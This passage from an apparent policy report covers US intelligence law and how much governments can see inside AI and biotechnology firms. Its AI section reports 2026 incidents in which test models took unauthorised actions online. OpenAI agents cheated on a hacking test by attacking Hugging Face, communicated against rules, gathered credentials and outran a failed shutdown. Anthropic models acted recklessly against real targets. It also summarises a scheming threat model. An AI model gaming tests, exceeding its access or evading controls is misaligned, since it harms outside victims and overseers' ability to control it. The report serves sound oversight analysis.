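- Section 6611 requires six organisations to name a senior official to coordinate their biotechnology work. They are ODNI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the FBI's intelligence branches and the Energy Department's intelligence office.
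- Section 6612 requires a plan to declassify information on foreign biological threats more quickly and share it with allies, companies and other federal departments.
- Section 6613 requires a plan to secure enough cleared experts, including people from the private sector. It must give the exact number of staff in each agency who work on biotechnology threats other than biological weapons, and a separate number for those who work on biological weapons.
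- Section 6614 requires intelligence support for officials who review foreign purchases of companies that hold biological data.
- Section 6615 requires a policy on the agencies' own purchases of products made with synthetic DNA and RNA, so that they buy American products and avoid risky Chinese suppliers.
- Section 6623 requires a strategy for coordinating foreign intelligence on emerging technologies and sharing it with departments responsible for regulation, science, public health and export controls.

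Section 6616 adds a strategy for closing intelligence gaps about Chinese investment in American biotechnology.

The staff count is the most revealing of these orders, because Congress would have little reason to demand an exact number if the agencies had already supplied a reliable one. Congress also separated the two groups, recognising that an expert on a state's weapons programme does not necessarily follow commercial gene synthesis. The count must show what jobs the staff do, which would help readers distinguish scientists from managers.

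Section 6623 is closest to the strategy Matheny proposed in 2023, but Congress asked only for better coordination, not the expanded collection he wanted, and did not mention companies. The list of departments that should receive the results is still useful because it covers the kind of health official who might ask about a start-up. The Act's AI provisions mostly concern protecting AI technology from theft and the agencies' own use of AI, including a ban on the Chinese app DeepSeek. They do not require a count of the specialists who follow foreign AI companies.

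In the same Act, Congress closed ODNI's National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which by law had led intelligence work on those subjects. An official within ODNI must now oversee that work. Congress also asked what had happened to everyone assigned to the centre on 1 August 2025, including those who had left intelligence work. If many of the centre's biologists left, the new senior officials may have fewer experts to coordinate.

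Congress also closed ODNI's Office of Engagement. Eleven months earlier, ODNI's directive *Strengthen, Expand, and Diversify Intelligence Community Engagements* had committed the agencies to deal regularly with "non-state entities", a term broad enough to include companies. ODNI still lists the directive among its current policies.

### Whether the agencies complied

The deadlines for the biotechnology orders passed on 18 March 2026. The technology strategy was due a month earlier, and the Director had 30 days after finishing it to send it to Congress. There appears to be no public confirmation that the agencies met any of these dates. That is weak evidence that they missed them, because Congress did not ask them to publish their plans or appointments. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence did not mention the deadlines in its August 2026 report on the next year's bill, but it may have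 been satisfied or put any complaint in the classified annex.

The Director must give Congress a National Intelligence Estimate on China's progress in biotechnology by 18 December 2026. This covers only part of the worldwide estimates that Matheny recommended.

The bills for 2027 would add further measures. The Senate committee approved its version by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, and the House committee approved its own in July. Federal News Network reports that the House version would require the Director to tell Congress how much the agencies spend on open-source intelligence and how many people they assign to it. Negotiators have since placed an intelligence bill inside the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and both chambers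 have yet to vote on it. Committee proposals can be dropped in such negotiations. For example, the 2026 Act left out the House committee's earlier reforms of open-source intelligence.

### Clearances for outside scientists

The agencies cannot discuss secret questions with outside experts who lack security clearances. In 2020, the House subcommittee called for faster clearances and suggested that some intelligence staff might not need one. Matheny wanted to clear hundreds of outside experts. The 2026 Act requires a plan to clear outside experts in biotechnology but sets no target number, and it requires the Director to use the agencies' existing and future budgets to pay for the work.

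Congress also told the Director to study an easier way for people who had left intelligence work within the past five years to regain access to classified information. They could do so after a records check and a written statement that nothing relevant had changed since their last investigation. This could help an agency consult a former analyst who now works for a biotechnology company, but not a scientist who has never held a clearance.

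The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says that new staff now get clearances faster. But like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, it is concerned that ODNI's clearance data are unreliable. Without better data, Congress cannot easily tell whether outside scientists are also getting through the process. The committee's bill would create a fellowship for intelligence employees to work at technology companies and then return to their agencies. The fellowship follows the National Academies' advice on personal contact more closely than clearances do, because it sends intelligence staff to where the research happens.

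### Does Matheny's claim still hold?

Matheny claims that commercial developers frequently fall outside US collection priorities. Outsiders still cannot check this, though he may well have known the rankings from his earlier government posts. The public rules suggest that if companies were missing, it was because officials had not chosen to include them. A Director could therefore add them without a new law, and may already have done so in secret.

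The claim is probably out of date for foreign AI as a topic. In 2026 the President ordered the agencies to prioritise it, and it would be surprising if the best-known Chinese developers were still missing from the list. We can infer less from the order about smaller companies, or about those in friendly countries whose work does not seem to threaten US security or competitiveness.

In biotechnology, the claim still looks largely right outside China. Congress has concentrated on foreign adversaries, Chinese companies and weapons, and the start-up in the example fits none of these categories. The new senior officials might take an interest in it, but they can only coordinate work their agency heads have chosen to do. The staff count under section 6613 would be the best available evidence of whether this is changing, but the Act does not require the Director to send it to Congress.

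## The legal limits on watching domestic companies

Ranking AI or biotechnology higher as an intelligence priority does little to reveal what American companies are doing, because US law largely forbids the intelligence agencies from spying on them. Regulators have more legal freedom to collect information from companies. The Constitution limits how they can demand it, but Congress could still require companies to disclose much more than it does now.

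### When a company counts as a US person

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the basic rules for US intelligence work. It gives special protection to "US persons": citizens, permanent residents, groups made up mainly of these people, and corporations that are incorporated in the United States and not directed and controlled by a foreign government. This definition covers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as a two-person biotechnology firm in Boston.

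Where a company is incorporated matters more than who owns it. The American subsidiary of a private Chinese company is a US person unless analysts can show that China's government controls it, which is often what they are trying to find out. Defense Department rules treat a subsidiary incorporated abroad as foreign even if an American company owns all of it. The British company within Google DeepMind would therefore be foreign, but its parent company and American staff would not.

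Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to collect information about US persons only for listed purposes and under procedures approved by the Attorney General. They can use public material and anything a company chooses to give them. They can also collect foreign intelligence, which the order defines as information about foreign governments, organisations and people, or international terrorists. Evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen an American company's AI model would qualify, but evidence that the model could help someone design a virus would qualify only if there was a foreign connection. The order also restricts secret participation in American organisations, so an agency could not simply have an officer take a job at an AI company under cover.

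The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police, subpoena and law enforcement powers, as well as "internal security functions", partly because members of Congress feared creating a secret police force. CIA officers can ask an American executive what she saw at a foreign laboratory, but they cannot order her company to hand over its records.

### The tests for electronic surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires a court order to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. A judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone line or account to be monitored. For a US person, being an agent usually means knowingly taking part in spying, sabotage or terrorism for a foreign power. The judge cannot base this finding solely on activities that the First Amendment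 protects, such as political speech. A company that does risky research for its own profit does not meet the test, even if the risk is great.

Section 702 of FISA lets agencies compel American communications and cloud providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. According to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Congress let the section lapse on 12 June 2026, but a court had approved a year of collection in March, and the Brennan Center for Justice calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to renew the programme through the annual defence bill before a Democratic majority more likely to reform it took over.

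The agencies cannot target an American AI company under section 702, although they may collect its messages to a foreign target. A company that carries foreign customers' communications could receive an order to hand those communications over, but the order would not cover the company's own research. When an intelligence report mentions an American company, the agency normally leaves out the company's name, and a reader who wants it must request it.

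Agencies can get around some of these limits by buying data. Commercial location data, for example, might show which engineers regularly visit a data centre, but not what they are training there. In November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to stop the government from buying personal information that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

### What the FBI and Homeland Security can do

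The FBI is both a police force and an intelligence agency, so it has more freedom inside the country. Under the Attorney General's 2008 guidelines, agents can open an "assessment" without evidence of wrongdoing if they have an authorised purpose, such as preventing a crime or a threat to national security. They can then read public records, interview people and use informants. A full investigation requires specific facts suggesting a crime or a national security threat. At that stage, agents can ask a judge for a search warrant if they have probable cause, and prosecutors can use a grand jury to subpoena documents.

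The FBI's intelligence powers over business records are narrow. It can issue national security letters for certain telephone, internet, bank and credit records without a judge's approval, but not for a laboratory's files. Congress let a much broader power to obtain business records under FISA expire in 2020. The remaining FISA power covered only transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, so the FBI could not use it to obtain an AI company's training records.

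The FBI can act when a foreign spy works at a laboratory or when someone there breaks the law. Training a very capable AI model is not in itself a federal crime. If agents hear that a company has built a dangerous model and has not disclosed it, their easiest option may be to visit the company and ask about it.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) depends even more on cooperation. Its Office of Intelligence and Analysis collects information openly or from public sources and shares warnings with state governments and companies. The office has misused this limited role. During protests in Portland, Oregon, in 2020, its staff circulated intelligence reports on two American journalists who had published leaked DHS documents. The department stopped the practice after *The Washington Post* revealed it.

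### Inspections and the need for a warrant

A regulator does not need to show a foreign connection, but the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a violation if the inspection follows a neutral plan.

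*New York v. Burger* (1987) is the leading case on warrantless inspections. Police entered a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the industry was "closely regulated". For warrantless inspections of such industries, it required a substantial government interest, a real need to inspect without a warrant, and a law that told owners what to expect and limited inspectors' discretion.

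The Court took a narrower view in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck it down 5–4 because owners had no chance to challenge a demand before facing punishment. The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which it said posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

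AI companies are not on the list either, and they have a short history of regulation. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court rejected the idea that a new industry must always be exempt from warrantless inspections, and gave nuclear power as an example. A law that covered only the most dangerous AI systems or biological work would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than one that covered every software company. Congress could also avoid much of the problem by letting a company challenge a demand for records before a judge, as *Patel* requires. That would give a dishonest company time to hide evidence, but inspectors could seek a warrant without notifying the company if they had reason to expect it to do so.

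Regulators can sometimes look from outside without permission. After Dow Chemical refused an inspection of its plant in Michigan, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hired a commercial photographer to photograph it from the air. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), but suggested that using satellite technology unavailable to the public might require a warrant. Officials can therefore probably photograph the outside of a data centre, but they cannot learn from the pictures what the models inside can do.

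### Trade secrets in government hands

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned information that a regulator needed but that a company could lose money by revealing. Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. Congress allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property.

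The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes property for public use. The result depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, the government had promised by law to keep trade secrets confidential, so breaking that promise could require payment. When the company submitted data after 1978, it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products.

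A government should decide how it will use secret information about AI models before collecting it. Giving a model's test results to a regulator in confidence is much less risky for the company than having them published or passed to a rival. Federal employees can already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authority.

However, Congress may not be able to make disclosure a condition of selling every product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for farmers' property. It distinguished raisins from Monsanto's dangerous pesticides. A company that makes an ordinary chatbot would compare itself to the raisin farmers. Regulators could more easily defend the pesticide comparison for a model that can help make a biological weapon.

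### When a reporting duty becomes compelled speech

A company can also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted some required disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about services that a business advertises. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that required clinics opposed to abortion to post notices about state services, including abortion.

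A duty to report facts, such as how much computing power an AI company used, is easier to defend than a duty to give opinions, such as whether its model is safe or biased. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this forced companies to take positions on disputed political questions.

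Confidential reports raise fewer problems. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court upheld a duty to report investments to the financial regulator, partly because the public was not the intended audience. The Supreme Court has not decided how these principles apply to reports on AI capabilities. The cases suggest that Congress could require the leading developers to file factual, confidential reports, while letting them challenge the requirement in court. No general federal duty of this kind exists, more because of political choices than because of the Constitution.

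### The Senate's plan to narrow domestic intelligence

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would move the agencies further from domestic matters in three ways.

Section 308 would bar the Director of National Intelligence from exercising police, subpoena or law enforcement powers or performing internal security functions, as the law already bars the CIA. The Director has no general subpoena power now, so this would mainly stop a future Director from claiming it. The ban on internal security functions could matter more because the bill does not define those functions.

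Section 506 would ban the DHS intelligence office from all clandestine collection and from any collection that targets a US person. The office's work would have to concern foreign threats, though it could still share information with American companies. Read literally, the ban would stop staff from compiling even newspaper articles about an American AI developer if that company was the target.

Section 609 would narrow the definition of "national intelligence", which helps determine what information the Director can see. The current definition covers threats to the United States, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and any other matter bearing on national or homeland security. The bill would replace all three with "foreign threats". An American laboratory's work on a dangerous virus could fall within the current definition even without foreign involvement, but it would not easily fall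 within the new one.

The committee would also write into law rules for revealing Americans' names in intelligence reports. Each request would need a written justification based on facts, and agencies would keep the records for at least ten years. At the same time, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wants more cooperation with AI developers. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme for the National Security Agency to share threat information with these developers.

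None of this is law yet. Both chambers still have to vote on the defence bill, and some of these measures may have been removed during negotiations. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* that negotiators had removed provisions to increase intelligence sharing with Israel, a subject the Senate committee's bill also covered.

### An intelligence chief in charge of domestic AI

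On 4 October 2026, President Trump chose Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other leaders as Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

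The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the 120 days end on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Michael will build a system for companies to report security breaches and other problems, and the President's science advisers will study AI risks, including biosecurity. But officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

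Clayton can tell intelligence agencies which foreign threats to study and ask them to warn American companies, but he cannot order a company to hand over a model, let inspectors in or answer questions. The task force also oversees a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. Trump calls it "morally binding", but that does not make it enforceable in court.

Some of Clayton's colleagues have stronger powers in their own jobs. The FTC can vote to order companies to file special reports on their business, even without suspecting a violation. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about AI investments and partnerships. The Pentagon can put reporting duties in its contracts, the President can use emergency industrial powers under the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department controls exports. Gold (2026) reported in *The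 national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on existing law, which makes these powers especially important.

Clayton's two jobs also make it harder to tell whether a company is cooperating freely. Intelligence agencies may accept information that an American company gives them voluntarily, but a company that the country's intelligence chief has just publicly warned may feel it has little choice. If section 308 became law, lawyers could argue about whether supervising American AI companies was an internal security function. The committee wrote the section before Trump created the task force, so the section did not settle that question.

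### Should the limits be looser?

Civil-liberties advocates have good historical reasons to distrust exceptions. The CIA is barred from internal security work, but it ignored the spirit of that ban during the Vietnam War, when its Operation CHAOS collected files on thousands of American protesters. From 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams. A Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed the details in the mid-1970s, and Congress passed FISA partly in response.

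AI companies hold even more personal material than the telegraph companies did, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. An agency with broad access to a developer's systems might see these conversations while looking for evidence about a model. Supporters of more monitoring reply that the law could give officials technical records but not customer data. They can also point out that tighter rules sometimes work. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' information in section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The fall does not show that the remaining searches were justified, and privacy groups still want a court to approve such searches.

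The security case for looser limits starts with the fact that many of the strongest AI models are American, so a system that mainly watches foreigners may miss the first sign of a serious accident or misuse. The FBI may lack grounds for a search until serious harm is close. Intelligence agencies also have technical experts and secret knowledge of foreign attacks that an ordinary regulator lacks.

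The government could get most of this information without spying. Congress could give a civilian regulator the power to demand records and inspect laboratories, and let intelligence agencies advise the regulator on foreign threats. Companies would know the rules and could challenge them in court. Officials say that section 702 supplies information for more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing, but that supports watching foreign targets, not American firms. A stronger case for secret collection would require evidence, which the public record does not yet contain, that companies are hiding dangers that inspections, subpoenas and whistleblowers could not uncover.

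A civilian regulator could still abuse its powers. In 2025, Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, sent the Justice Department mortgage fraud allegations against New York's attorney general and a Democratic senator. Both were prominent opponents of Trump and denied wrongdoing. In June 2026, Trump chose Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump stands by decision to name Pulte to intel role* described a revolt in Congress that threatened the renewal of section 702. The episode shows why legislators consider who will hold a surveillance power as well as what the law allows.

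Officials could use AI monitoring in a similar way, by repeatedly investigating a company whose executives criticised the President while accepting a friendlier company's assurances. They could also pass a developer's secrets to a rival that sells to the government. Fixed reporting thresholds would make selective treatment easier to spot, and separating the people who inspect companies from those who award contracts would reduce the temptation to misuse what inspectors learn. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials cannot threaten companies with regulatory action to punish or suppress someone else's speech. But a company can rely on that ruling only if it knows about a threat and is willing to challenge it, and a challenge is difficult when the same officials control its contracts or the release of its next model.

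## What AI companies know before governments do

An AI company can work with a new model for months before anyone outside can test it. US intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American developers to learn about such models, and no general federal law makes developers report what they have built. Officials therefore learn about most unreleased American models from the companies, if at all. But the security incidents of 2026 show that a company can have records of what its models did without anyone there understanding them.

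### From training run to public release

A model usually passes through five stages on its way to the public.

| Stage | What the company knows | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model's design, data, training compute and rate of improvement | Chip purchases, data centres and job advertisements, but rarely which model is in training |
| Internal testing | Test scores, failures and behaviour without safeguards | Almost nothing, unless the company invites a tester or the model affects an outside system |
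| Internal deployment | Who uses the model, for what, and how much it speeds up their work | Leaks, staff remarks and whatever the company publishes |
| Limited release | How selected customers use the model and what goes wrong | Often the model's name; chosen partners can test it |
| Public release | How all its customers use the model | What the released version can do, but not its parameters or training data |

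*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff may use the model to write code or run experiments, and some models are never released outside the organisation. Training, testing and internal use also overlap. Developers test early versions of a model while still training it, and staff may rely on one version while colleagues test the next.

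The physical signs of a frontier AI model are strongest during training. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a company can then run it on only a few. Running thousands of copies takes far more chips, but from outside they look the same as chips that serve customers.

A company can learn things from using its own model internally that its tests did not show. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited use. An outside tester with only the original tests would have missed the same problems.

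Outsiders often know something about a model by the time of its limited release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was holding back Astra, and almost three weeks later the company was still calling the model "upcoming". The government had just briefed some companies on its framework for reviewing such models, but those companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models.

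Even after a public release, a developer may know things about its model that governments don't. Developers often test a model's hacking skills without the safeguards they add for customers, because they want to measure everything it can do. Outsiders who test the public version get a more restricted product. The June 2026 executive order ties the early access it requests to a release, so that access does not cover a model that a company keeps to itself.

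### Results from unreleased models

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

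Mathematicians could check the proofs but not the model that produced them. The manuscripts did not show how long OpenAI had been able to produce such work, or whether the model was equally good at tasks with more direct security uses, such as finding software flaws. Officials may have had a private briefing, but anyone who judged OpenAI by its public products would have underestimated it until the company chose to publish.

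OpenAI's figures on its own research are even harder to obtain from outside. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

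Nobody can calculate these percentages from a public model, because they depend on which tasks OpenAI's staff delegated and how the work turned out. They also leave out the work staff kept for themselves, so they do not measure how much of the company's research AI now does. A government that wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its own development would need such figures regularly from every leading developer, but OpenAI could stop publishing its figures at any time.

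### Who found out first in 2026

The year's security incidents are a better test of how much governments can see inside AI companies than the research results are, because the companies did not plan the incidents. In each case below, a model under training or testing took unauthorised actions on the internet.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company discovered it | Notice to government | Publication |
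|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | Date not public | 9 September |
| Three other Claude models enter outside systems | From April | 24 July | Date not public | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From about 10 July, after unauthorised internet access in May | Staff saw early signs in late May; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement, date not public; OpenAI's date not public | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
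| OpenAI agent reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | Within about 15 minutes | Date not public | 25 September |

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, and that an internal research model never intended for release drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for answers to the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages against OpenAI's rules, about 700 of which joined the attack.

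Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, KQED reported. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but when it went public on 16 July, nobody had yet traced the agent to OpenAI. Matheny had raised this problem of attribution with the Senate. OpenAI traced the agent using its own records, after a security alert on 19 July.

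OpenAI could have acted much earlier. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing until almost eight weeks after the team's discovery.

There appears to be no public record of when OpenAI or Anthropic told the US government about any of these incidents. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities about the Hugging Face incident, and the FBI declined to comment. Officials may still have known, since a company can tell them privately. OpenAI arguably did not have to report the attack. According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law.

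An announcement by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations for incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began two days after the announcement and found three incidents within a day. A misconfiguration had left a supposedly closed test environment connected to the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, which might never have come to light without the review.

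In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that an earlier review had missed. The company discovered it seven months after it happened, then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious. Only the developer holds such records, so no intelligence agency could do this search from outside.

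Anthropic also revised its account of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had said it believed the targets were part of a simulation. After more analysis, the company concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims based on what Claude had said. A government that relied on the July account would have received it quickly but been too reassured by it.

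Outsiders did make some discoveries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The government knew about these actions because its own staff were running the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model's internet access was intentional in that case.

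Transluce, an independent research lab, searched data on the open web and, without needing access to any company, found signs that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence of any impact. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. This is effectively open-source intelligence, and an agency could gather it too, but only when a model leaves traces in public places.

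The September incident shows how much faster discovery can be when a company is monitoring its models, though OpenAI's detection had improved more than its control. Its monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that procedures OpenAI had announced a month earlier gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alert as a false alarm or pause the run.

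OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The public learned of this pause on 25 September. An earlier two-week pause began in late July, and OpenAI announced it on 18 August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) treats the second pause as a sign that the security improvements made after the first were insufficient. The delay before the public learned of each pause also matters for monitoring, because if outsiders cannot tell that a leading developer has halted its most advanced work, they will struggle to tell when it starts again.

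The fall from seven months to 15 minutes is not a reliable trend, because the incidents differ and the table can only include those that someone has found and disclosed.

### The case that internal use concentrates power

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made their argument in 2025, before any of these incidents. They reasoned that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company, so a company may gain most from a very capable model by having it do their work. The developer with the best model then improves fastest, and its next model is even better. That developer also has less reason to sell its strongest system or tell anyone about it, because doing so could help rivals catch up. Some models might only ever be used inside the company.

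The argument then considers two scenarios. In the first, the company unknowingly gives research work to a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could gain computing resources and influence over its successors before anyone noticed. In the second, the model follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people who control it. Rapid internal progress could give a company economic and political power that voters, competitors and officials could not see and therefore not check.

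The incidents support the claim that serious risks can arise before release, but they lend less support to the fear that models will scheme. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to agents trying to cheat on a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents drifted from their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group, which is closer to what Stix and colleagues describe, though none of the incidents amounted to a long-term secret plan.

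There is even less evidence about power. OpenAI's agents are doing more of its research, as the argument predicts, yet Anthropic and Google still compete with it at the frontier. If internal use had given one company a decisive lead, one might expect its public models to show it. Stix and colleagues would reply that such a company would hold back its best models. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory almost impossible to test with public information. They also acknowledge that they found no public evidence either way on whether companies use internal models with little scrutiny.

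Their proposal is useful whether or not the theory is right. Before a company uses a highly advanced model internally, it would tell selected officials what the model can do, how it performed in tests and what safety measures apply. In return, governments might offer access to energy or help with security. Officials could then see whether one company was gaining a large lead over the others. California already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

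### Voluntary disclosure and the risks of saying too much

Companies can fairly reply that they already disclose a great deal. OpenAI published a dated account of the Hugging Face attack that included a warning it had missed, and it gave two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, data for an independent investigation. Its first announcement also led Anthropic to look for similar problems. A law might have produced less disclosure, since existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make this point about the laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, although they want stronger ones.

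Voluntary disclosure is weak because the company decides what to reveal and when. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an incident that OpenAI kept to itself while it was dealing with Hugging Face. The company has since promised a framework for deciding what to disclose. Openness can also be bad for business because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. The record of 2026 may therefore make the most candid developers look the most careless.

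Another objection is that early disclosure helps the wrong people. Attackers can use a detailed description of a weakness before the company has fixed it. Rivals learn from news of a breakthrough that a line of research works, and thieves learn which company to target. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

These are good reasons to delay publication, but weaker reasons to keep the government uninformed. A confidential notice would help attackers and rivals less than publication would, provided officials could keep it secret. Companies have reason to doubt that, since in August they did not even know who in government would have access to the models they submitted for review. They could reduce the risk by first sending a short notice that something had happened, without the details a thief would want.

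### Four kinds of missing information

Governments could close some of these gaps much more easily than others. The easiest to close is not knowing that a model exists, because a company could report a new model in one sentence. Without that report, an analyst can only guess from the company's chips. OpenAI, for example, was training several research models in May and June, but the public did not learn until 21 July that one of them had attacked Hugging Face.

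A model's capabilities are harder to establish, and the developer may not know them either. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, 93 percent were among those 198. Agents that were supposed to work alone pooled their discoveries and broke into real systems. A single agent's score would have greatly understated what hundreds of agents could do together.

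Officials also learn little from test results about how a company uses a model. The same model poses very different risks depending on whether it only answers staff questions or can change the code that trains its successor. To judge those risks, an official would need to know which systems the model can reach, how many copies are running and who reviews their work. This information is in access records and activity logs, and a company can change these arrangements in an afternoon without changing the model.

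Security is the hardest of the four to judge from a company's own statements. Someone might steal the model, or the model might get around the controls meant to contain it. Barnett notes that the files for the leading open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that it may be impossible to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Even if OpenAI had described its improved controls to the government in good faith in August, it would have missed the gap that its agent found on 20 September.

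## Why private biology laboratories are hard to watch

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of chips, but a small team can work with dangerous viruses or bacteria in a rented warehouse, using equipment that hospitals and universities also own. Whether any US official has to know about the work depends mainly on who pays for it and whether the organism is on a government list, so a private laboratory that takes no federal money and avoids listed organisms can operate legally with very little federal oversight.

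### Which rules reach a private laboratory

No single US law covers laboratory safety. These are the main federal rules and what brings a laboratory under each of them.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it bind a company with no federal money? |
|---|---|---|
| Select-agent rules | Possessing, using or transferring a listed organism or toxin, such as anthrax or ricin | Yes |
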